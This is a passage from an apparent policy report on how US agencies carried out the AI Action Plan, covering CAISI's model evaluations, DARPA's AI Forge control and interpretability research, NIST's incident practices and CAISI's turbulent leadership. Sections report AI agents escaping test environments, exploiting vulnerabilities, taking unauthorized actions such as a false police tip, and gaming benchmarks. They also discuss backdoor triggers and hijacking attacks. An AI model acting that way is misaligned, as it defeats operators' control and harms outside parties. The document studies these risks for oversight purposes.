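Download figures are a poor measure of adoption. Lambert and Brand's totals differ greatly from CAISI's because they excluded older kinds of models, such as GPT-2, and removed extreme daily spikes. Still, other counts also show that Chinese models have spread widely. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 percent. It also reproduces a chart from CAISI's DeepSeek report showing that, by February 2025, developers were uploading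 more new models derived from Chinese models than from American ones.

But the plan was concerned with the American economy, and worldwide downloads do not show how many American hospitals, banks or power companies use Chinese models. A small survey of those organizations would be more useful for that purpose than a more precise download count.

### Political purpose

Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American products. He said it was clear from the report that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. He went further than CAISI, which, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, described its results as preliminary and said that including a model did not mean endorsing it.

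It is reasonable to suspect CAISI of bias, since it belongs to a department that promotes American exports and its instructions single out one government's propaganda. But its later reports include findings that an office seeking only to help American companies would probably have left out. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival, that public attacks failed to hijack GLM-5.2, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Politics more plausibly affected which subjects CAISI studied and how Lutnick described the results than the scores themselves.

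### Backdoors and foreign intelligence

CAISI has published much less on backdoors. Neither NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation nor the four later reports include results from a search for one. Hijacking tests are not a substitute, because they measure whether an outsider can mislead a model, while a backdoor would be built in by the developer. Running a model on American servers would stop it from sending data to its developer in ordinary use, but would not remove behavior the developer had trained into it.

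Backdoors are also harder to test for. Testers do not know the trigger and cannot try every phrase, so finding no backdoor would give limited reassurance. They could still test likely triggers, such as the names of government agencies or military contractors, by comparing the security of the code a model writes with and without them. CAISI may have done such work privately, and publishing the triggers it tried would help a malicious developer choose others.

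The plan also gives CAISI a part in collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects, and most of that work would be secret. The closest public equivalent is a short profile of Z.ai in the GLM-5.2 report, which covers the company's origins among researchers at Tsinghua University, its stock market listing in January 2026 and its 2025 revenue of $105 million. An analyst could have compiled the profile from public information.

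### What CAISI publishes about American models

The plan mentions publishing evaluations only in its task on Chinese talking points. CAISI's record matches this, as it has published accounts of only a few of its many evaluations with American developers.

CAISI was also less willing to single out weak American models. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attack success rates differed sharply between models but does not name the best or worst, although CAISI had named DeepSeek's models and given their failure rates.

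The difference is partly due to access. CAISI can publish what it learns from a downloaded model without permission, but it can see American developers' unreleased models only if they agree to share them.

That reason does not apply to ordinary capability scores, because CAISI has already published some of them. Its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 includes American models for comparison, tested with some of their safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can write exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. Until it stopped publishing its research, CAISI could have released a similar table for each major American model without revealing how to attack it.

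## Research on interpretability, control and evaluation methods

CAISI's tests show what a model did but rarely explain why. In the plan, the White House said that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood" and recommended research on interpretability (explaining a model's outputs from its internal computations), AI control (keeping even an untrustworthy system within its permitted actions) and adversarial robustness (resisting attempts to make a model misbehave). It also wanted better evaluation methods and better preparation for AI failures.

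### AI Forge

The plan's main research action was a technology development program on all three problems, to be led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) as partners. The program now exists as AI Forge. Its guide for university researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the plan's recommendation in full, and the agencies also talked to the people who wrote the plan while preparing it.

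In January 2026, the agencies met with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. On June 1, DARPA published 15 research challenges, five in each area, and asked universities to describe what they could contribute.

DARPA argues that national security requires AI that can work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise it and pass strict certification. It says companies neglect these needs because meeting them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This explanation is convincing for some of the challenges, such as stopping an agent from carrying secrets out of a classified system, but less so for robustness, since banks and hospitals also have strong reasons to want agents that outsiders cannot hijack.

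### What AI Forge wants to find out

Many current interpretability methods find only correlations. For example, when a model labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, researchers might see that one of the model's internal components was unusually active. The component may have produced the label, or it may respond to any large truck. Researchers can check by switching the component off and running the model again. If the label changes, the component helped cause the original label. DARPA wants causal methods to work on large models, so that operators can predict how a model will behave under stress as well as explain its past decisions.

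Users cannot always inspect a model's internals, because its developer may keep the weights secret. DARPA therefore also wants ways to trace failures without that access, especially failures that develop over many steps. An agent that manages spare parts might misread an inventory record on Monday and ship the wrong engines on Friday. To find the cause, investigators need reliable records of everything the agent did in between.

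Automatic explanations may be fluent but not match what the model did, and people may then trust the model more than they should. DARPA asks researchers to combine such explanations with continuous checks on whether they are correct.

DARPA defines control more broadly than the definition above, as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". It wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also wants verifiable records of where each part of an AI system came from, including parts that other AI agents wrote.

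DARPA goes further than the plan, which considered malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems. In its challenge on sandboxes, which are enclosed environments that limit what an agent can reach, DARPA assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. One of DARPA's examples is an automated scientist that goes rogue. DARPA also describes two ways training can go wrong. The training objective may fail to capture what people want, or a model may learn something that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers have worried about both for years. The plan mentions neither, but the program it called for will fund work on them.

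DARPA also writes that today's benchmarks do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in the real world, partly because capable agents can learn that they are in a test and game it. Progress on this problem would make CAISI's results more trustworthy.

The robustness goal in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), is AI that keeps its integrity and performance even under attack from "a thinking adversary". The word "thinking" matters because an attacker who fails will try something else, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed.

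DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By November 2026, the program's website, described in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed nine challenges for the second round, down from 15. It also listed a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. One control challenge now covered agents that do research and development on their own.

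### Money and pace

University teams will do the research in projects of up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more each, according to its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gives no total for the program. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million for labor and overhead, with cloud computing on top, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. If "several" means five to ten projects at that cap, the program would spend $7.5 million to $15 million a year on research teams.

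Computing may matter as much as the cash, because university researchers rarely have the machines to study the largest models. According to the guide, the program will give them access to frontier-scale computing and models. Teams estimate how much computing they need, and the program has set no fixed limit per project.

Each university can submit one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council chooses teams for a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. A contractor, Riverside Research, negotiates their contracts. The one-proposal limit gives small universities a fair chance, but a university with several strong groups can enter only one of them. National laboratories cannot take part, which excludes the Energy Department's weapons scientists. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, though other foreign researchers can work on one with approval.

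The program expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so the results should be widely useful. A developer could use a better interpretability tool on its commercial models without asking DARPA. Foreign rivals could use the tool too, though sharing a way to understand or restrain a model is less worrying than sharing a more capable model.

Universities were keen to take part. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's main page, reports nearly 130 responses to the request. In August 2026, however, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* notes that the first round of proposals has since closed, but the program's website showed no awards in November, and there was no other public sign of one. Projects can last 12 months, so a team that won an award in December 2026 might not finish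 until December 2027, almost two and a half years after the White House published the plan.

That is slow for a field in which frontier models change every few months, but not unusual for a new government program that needs a research agenda, a nonprofit administrator and contracts with universities. It is too early to judge AI Forge by its research, but the program's short projects and regular revisions should help it keep up once the work begins.

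Policy groups mostly welcomed the idea. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, liked the program and wanted it to cover neglected topics, such as how multiple AI agents interact. The Federation of American Scientists had also argued that the government should favor interpretable AI in its purchasing, especially for high-stakes uses. The White House adopted the research program but not the purchasing preference, which would have encouraged developers to use the new methods in their products.

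### The hackathon and the R&D strategic plan

The plan recommended two other actions on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's launch announcement for AI Forge mentions neither, so it does not show what happened to them.

One of the plan's proposals was a hackathon, a short, intensive event at which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security, among other things. The plan did not name a leader, set a budget or give a date, so any of the agencies involved could reasonably have waited for another to begin. The public hijacking competition that CAISI analyzed shows what such an event can produce, but it covered only security. A contest on transparency would be harder to design, because judges can easily tell whether an attack worked but may disagree about whether an explanation of a model's behavior is correct.

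The other action concerned the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets priorities for federal AI research. The White House wanted the "forthcoming" edition to prioritize fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness, along with research into new kinds of AI. Earlier editions came out in 2016, 2019 and 2023. The last of these, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), kept the eight strategies from 2019 and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

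A strategic plan can influence many agencies' research budgets for years, so a priority in it could matter more than a single program. But the plan provides no money by itself. AI Forge takes its mandate directly from the Action Plan, so it could start without a new edition of the strategic plan.

### Guidance for evaluations

The plan's section on evaluations called for guidelines to help agencies run their own tests, and for meetings at least twice a year on how to build such tests. In October 2026, the trade site ExecutiveGov listed neither among NIST's recent AI efforts, but the list was short, so NIST may have done one or both.

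Agencies need such guidelines because general benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on particular jobs, and small tests can mislead. Suppose a benefits office tests two models on 200 letters from the public. The first sorts 172 correctly (86 percent) and the second 164 (82 percent). The office might buy the first model because it scored higher. But if the results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the second model could well be better. The office would need to test each model on about 650 letters before a 4-point difference exceeded the margin. Good guidelines would explain this to an official with no training in statistics.

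The two large 2026 workshops connected with the plan only partly match the meetings the White House described. The AI Forge workshop in January was about choosing research problems, and a NIST workshop in May was about handling AI failures. Participants at both discussed subjects relevant to evaluation, but neither workshop was mainly about how to build evaluations.

The suggestion that regulators use evaluations in applying existing law appears in the section's introduction, not in its list of actions, so no agency is responsible for following it up. It could still be useful. For example, federal law already forbids lenders from discriminating by race, and a regulator could test a bank's model with pairs of loan applications that differ only in details that suggest the applicant's race. If the model treated the two applications in a pair differently, the regulator would have evidence it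 could use to enforce that law.

### NIST's test platform and hidden data

In July 2026, NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation program. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the program will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. ExecutiveGov describes the data as "sequestered", meaning that NIST withholds it from the people whose models it tests.

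Hidden test data matters because a model may have learned the answers to public tests during training. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions on a 100-question test by its own ability, but has memorized the answers to 50 of them. It will get those 50 right and about 30 of the other 50, for a score of about 80. A buyer who relied on that score would find that the model did worse on new questions.

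Developers can also inflate scores without memorization. A company might train 20 versions of a model, run each on the same public test and announce the best result. If every version had a true ability of 60 percent and their scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would score about 69 on a 100-question test by luck alone. A tester who controls the questions can limit the number of attempts.

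Keeping the data hidden takes work because a developer receives the test questions whenever a tester sends them to a model running on the developer's servers. NIST would have to run the model on its own machines, get the developer to promise not to keep the questions, or replace the questions regularly. A government laboratory with no model to sell is a good choice to hold the data, but it should still let a few independent experts check the questions for mistakes.

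The testbeds in the plan were to be real-world settings in fields such as agriculture, transportation and health care, although ExecutiveGov also uses the term for NIST's program. Hidden questions can test whether a model reads medical scans accurately but not whether a tired nurse will notice its errors, which a hospital trial might show. In August, NIST signed an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science to advance AI work, which could lead to more practical tests.

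The plan called for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST consortium on measurement. The consortium now has a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents. Its members commented on the guidance for AI incidents that NIST published in October. For measurement, the benchmark Scale AI built with CAISI is a clearer result of the approach the White House wanted.

### Incident response

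The White House wanted the government's existing emergency procedures to cover AI failures, so that a failing system would do as little damage as possible to critical services. NIST and CAISI were to work on this with industry.

NIST held its workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes the problems they raised. Responders can disconnect an infected computer, but an AI agent may hold passwords and permissions for a dozen online services, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it, and responders also have to cancel its permissions. Incidents are also hard to reproduce because a model may respond differently to the same input.

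NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm. The second part would be the larger change because traditional incident response focuses on intrusions, and an AI system can do serious damage without one.

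On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST called them a step toward the plan's recommendation on incident response. The practices came after several leading AI companies said over the summer that their models had escaped from testing environments, according to The Vanguard USA.

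The practices concern what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set or undermine human oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration had by then ordered agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and control of physical machinery. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

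| Stage | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; send their network traffic through a monitored gateway; attack the controls before relying on them; use independent auditors; start or resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; attack the monitors to check that they work |
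| Respond | Decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails; preserve the model and its environment for investigators |
| Recover | Check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent |
| Report | Meet legal duties; voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses; inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate |

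The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is a striking assumption in a document that carries out part of the AI Action Plan, because it implies that American models will routinely defy their own developers.

The definition leaves out actions that an attacker causes by hijacking an agent or planting a backdoor, because the agencies count these as instructed. This makes sense for classifying incidents, since existing cybersecurity rules already cover attacks. It is less useful during an emergency, when an operator may not know whether a misbehaving agent is following an attacker's orders or acting on its own. In both cases, the operator should first stop the agent, keep the evidence and warn anyone it may have harmed.

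A sharper criticism appeared in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. He counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, such as an Australian government health portal. The victims were not training or evaluating an agent, so the practices are not written for them. Mitiga benefits if more organizations worry about this, but the gap is real, because a website owner can't follow advice about how a laboratory should configure its sandbox.

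He also gives examples of long delays. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach. These cases show the weakness of voluntary reporting "as early as feasible". However, a legal deadline would help with only part of the problem. New York's 72-hour period starts only once a company has reason to believe there was an incident, so better detection would have mattered more than a deadline in the Philadelphia case. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

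The plan's other main action on incidents was for CISA to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow during a cyber incident. CISA's work on the October practices does not replace that task, because a laboratory that has lost control of an experimental agent needs different instructions from a benefits agency whose chatbot has leaked private records.

### Safety or adoption

DARPA and the NSF justify AI Forge largely by its expected effect on AI adoption. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the program as based on the principle that early-stage research in these areas can speed the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. DARPA calls this a hypothesis. The White House gives a similar reason for wanting the research.

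Supporters of AI safety have welcomed the same program for a different reason. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, presents the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted the research agenda among the plan's policies for more oversight of AI.

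Both groups can be right, because unreliability often makes a system both dangerous and hard to sell. A commander should not use an agent whose actions they can't predict, so research that makes the agent predictable removes both a danger and an obstacle to using it. A method for finding hidden goals in a military agent might also work on a commercial model, whatever DARPA's reason for funding it.

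The aims conflict when safety measures slow a system down. DARPA asks for sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness" and for ways to correct an agent without disrupting a fast operation. It notes that checking every action beforehand may take too long, and suggests requiring real-time approval only for high-stakes actions. This is a reasonable compromise if people can tell in advance which actions are high-stakes. They will sometimes be wrong, and a program devoted only to safety would spend more effort on cases where the military should accept a slower agent or not use one.

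Successful research could also increase total harm. If new control methods halved the failure rate of military AI agents and commanders responded by using three times as many, the number of failures would rise by 50 percent. That might still be worthwhile if the agents did dangerous work in place of soldiers, but to judge this, officials would need to count failures, for example through incident reports, as well as measure failure rates.

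The October practices serve safety more directly. They apply to experimental agents that have no customers yet, and they advise companies to stop when controls fail. NIST also expects them to strengthen public confidence in AI development, so they are partly meant to encourage adoption. Their weakness is that each company decides whether to follow them and what risk its leaders will accept. A company under pressure to release a model could hold a review, declare itself satisfied and continue, and no official would be responsible for checking.

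## CAISI's money, staff, leadership and independence

Under the October practices, a company that loses control of an agent should tell CAISI and the NSA. CAISI is small for this role, with about 30 employees in 2026. That year it lost two directors in three months, and officials reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its findings.

### Budget and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times that. The extra money is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for technology projects. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the sources differ only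 on whether to count the loan. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of its current money unless Congress replaces it.

CAISI had roughly 30 staff and the UK institute three times that, according to Gold's August CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Fifteen million dollars comes to about $500,000 per employee to cover salaries, computing and contractors.

The White House gave CAISI far more work than it could do well on its budget. If CAISI divided its staff evenly among the plan's 16 tasks, each would get about two people. That is enough to advise another agency on its incident playbook, but not to run an uplift study with enough volunteers to detect a modest effect. AI Forge alone might spend as much on university teams in a year as CAISI's entire budget.

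CAISI coped better with the testing it leads, completing more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A small expert team can run the same benchmarks on many models. Attacking a model's safeguards takes longer, and the UK institute seems to be ahead of CAISI in that work. Transformer points out that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is not conclusive, because CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies or the government kept private.

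### Recruitment and a four-day director

The plan recommended that CAISI recruit leading AI researchers. Transformer reported that CAISI's technical staff was widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. By August, Gold described Christiano as CAISI's former senior technical adviser, so he seems to have left over the summer. The Associated Press also mentions departures but doesn't give a number.

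An AI policy expert told Gold that "you have to be a missionary to do this job". The expert thought CAISI needed a director who understood the technology and the politics and was well known enough to attract other specialists. It had gone some time without a settled director. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

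In April 2026 CAISI briefly had a director who met at least the technical requirement. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post's report. The unnamed people said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration, partly because it had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

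The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, but gave no reason. The department chose Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

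The decision probably hurt recruitment, whoever made it. Most people who know how to evaluate frontier models learned at a handful of companies, including Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher considering a government job would have noticed what happened to Burns.

### The halt in public reports

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which seemed to confirm its place in the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. A few days later, the announcement disappeared from the agency's website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked CAISI to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning. At the time, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to the industry were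 fighting over AI policy, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

Gold's sources also said that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and barred it from meetings with other agencies. Most of CAISI's work under the plan involves other agencies, so a lasting ban would have severely limited that work. The ban had probably ended or loosened by October, when NIST, with the NSA and CISA, published its practices for AI agents.

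On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on access to models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The directive came amid worry that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

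A short pause in publishing would have been defensible, because officials were setting up a classified testing process and needed to decide what belonged in it, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But CAISI's published reports had been mostly scores and general findings, which are much less dangerous. In November, five months after the Journal's story, the Associated Press still said CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

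The first public objection from Congress came from a Republican. On June 26, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a larger role for the NSA and wanted it to work with CAISI. He only copied in Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who was nominally in charge of CAISI.

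CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the reported order. Both are Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for foreign systems or meant the pause to cover only American ones. Neither Gizmodo's summary nor any official statement makes clear which.

### A second departure and questions from Congress

Fall resigned on July 20, three months after his appointment. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason and that Trump's spokesperson declined to comment.

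An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department may have planned this, but in April it had introduced Fall as CAISI's "next Director", according to The Daily Signal. Raman had led NIST for less than three weeks when Fall resigned, so his search can't have been long. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November, almost four months later, Raman was still doing both jobs.

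On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why Burns and Fall had lost their posts, why CAISI had removed the information about its agreements, and why it could not publish its assessments. He asked for answers by September 1. He wrote that the White House had ousted both directors, but in Fall's case the department confirmed only a resignation.

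Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the plan had asked it to publish. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro left these results out when it was published on May 1, more than a month before the Journal reported the pause, so the pause cannot be the whole explanation. CAISI may have dropped the test to save time, or run it and kept the results private.

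### The new name and the move toward the White House

Trump signed an order on September 29 telling the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the order's argument that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists coined the older term. The new usage is confusing because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. By the next day NIST had changed the title of its main AI web page to "Super intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

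This was the office's second renaming in about 16 months. It changed less about the office than the first, which came with a new list of tasks from Lutnick.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on the same day as the order, may affect CAISI more. In it, leading AI companies promised internal controls and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The four commitments that RedState quotes do not mention CAISI. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would play if companies hire their own evaluators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that some risks are hard for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information. A company can also limit a private evaluator's access or end the contract, although it can do much the same to CAISI under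 a voluntary agreement.

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members he named were the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of them works at the Commerce Department. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. The group's charter also includes finding ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents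 under existing authorities, so any new legal powers for CAISI would have to come from elsewhere.

Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the story but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information's two main sources, both unnamed, explained the move differently:

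- A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier. That would have been in April, the month Burns came and went.
- A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

Each account suits the person who gave it. Lutnick looks cooperative in the first, and in the second the White House is fixing a problem that his department caused. In both accounts, the White House was taking a larger part in running CAISI.

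On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers. The October and November stories may describe the same arrangement, and no official had publicly confirmed either.

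Cairncross left his job on November 19, days after technology failures disrupted air travel and banking. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) cites a person close to the White House who said he had been fired. Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump* cites a person close to Cairncross who said he had resigned. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him temporarily. Cairncross was one of the two officials who were to supervise CAISI's leaders, and reportedly one of those who had stopped its public reports. It is unclear whether Davies will keep the supervision arrangement or the halt on reports.

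### Influence or silence

The Associated Press cites an argument that the move toward the White House could help CAISI, because being closer to Trump could make the office more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The best evidence for this view is how little influence the office had when it was further away. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If CAISI's leaders had worked more closely with them, its evidence might have had more influence.

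Kratsios also has a reason to want CAISI to finish its tasks under the plan, because his office oversees the plan's implementation.

Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief on the Super Intelligence Force frames model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this framing neglects AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and he thinks officials should explain their decisions in public.

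The critics have stronger evidence that officials want to control what CAISI publishes than that officials acted to please the industry. Someone removed the May announcement, and the White House never denied the June pause. But OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and soon after the Journal reported the pause, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Secrecy and the fight over who controls testing explain the pause better than deference to companies does, though a company with an embarrassing result would have little reason to object to the secrecy.

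The hoped-for benefits had not appeared by early November. The Associated Press still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million, and the office had no permanent director. The White House had been able to stop the reports even when CAISI's officials worked entirely within the Commerce Department, so keeping them there would not by itself protect their findings.

British experience suggests that an evaluation institute can be close to political leaders and still have its findings made public. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet American companies include the institute's findings in reports they publish. The comparison with CAISI is imperfect because most frontier models are American and the British government has less to lose when one of them does badly.

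### Bills to put CAISI into law

CAISI still exists only by decision of the Commerce Department, so Congress could make it more secure. The bill that had gone furthest by the summer of 2026 was the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee debated and revised in the last week of June. According to Transformer, the bill would write CAISI's current work into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority.

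Some lawmakers had wanted more than $20 million, but House rules prevented the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let CAISI do much the same work as now, "but maybe a little bit better". Even with $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Passing the bill would not guarantee the money, because Congress provides it through separate spending laws.

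The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would authorize $100 million for CAISI, more than the British institute receives. It would also move the office out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats thought the draft overrode too many state laws. When Transformer wrote about it in the summer, its sponsors had not introduced it as a single bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

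Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department. One reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning the public about a profitable American product. The Energy Department has weapons expertise and the computers for large tests. But it does much of its work in secret, so moving CAISI there might make the publication problem worse.

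Writing CAISI's current tasks into law would make the office harder to abolish and might help it hire, but it would not necessarily stop an official from withholding a report. To prevent that, Congress would need to require publication, perhaps of a summary of each evaluation with dangerous details removed. The Associated Press compares AI testing with government crash tests, in which federal researchers share their data with the public and set safety standards. Budd and Khanna, who come from different parties, both objected to the halt, so a publication rule could attract bipartisan support.

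The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will lapse. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political action committee for AI safety, predicted in August that major AI legislation would pass within eight months. For him to be right, the new Democratic majorities would have to pass a bill by about April and either get Trump to sign it or override his veto.

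## The June 2026 executive order on government access before release

In the weeks when officials were stopping CAISI's public reports, the Trump administration was setting up another way to test AI models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which turned the plan's general call for evaluation into a procedure with a test, a threshold and a time limit. The procedure covers only the danger of hacking. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps defend government networks, decides which models it applies to.

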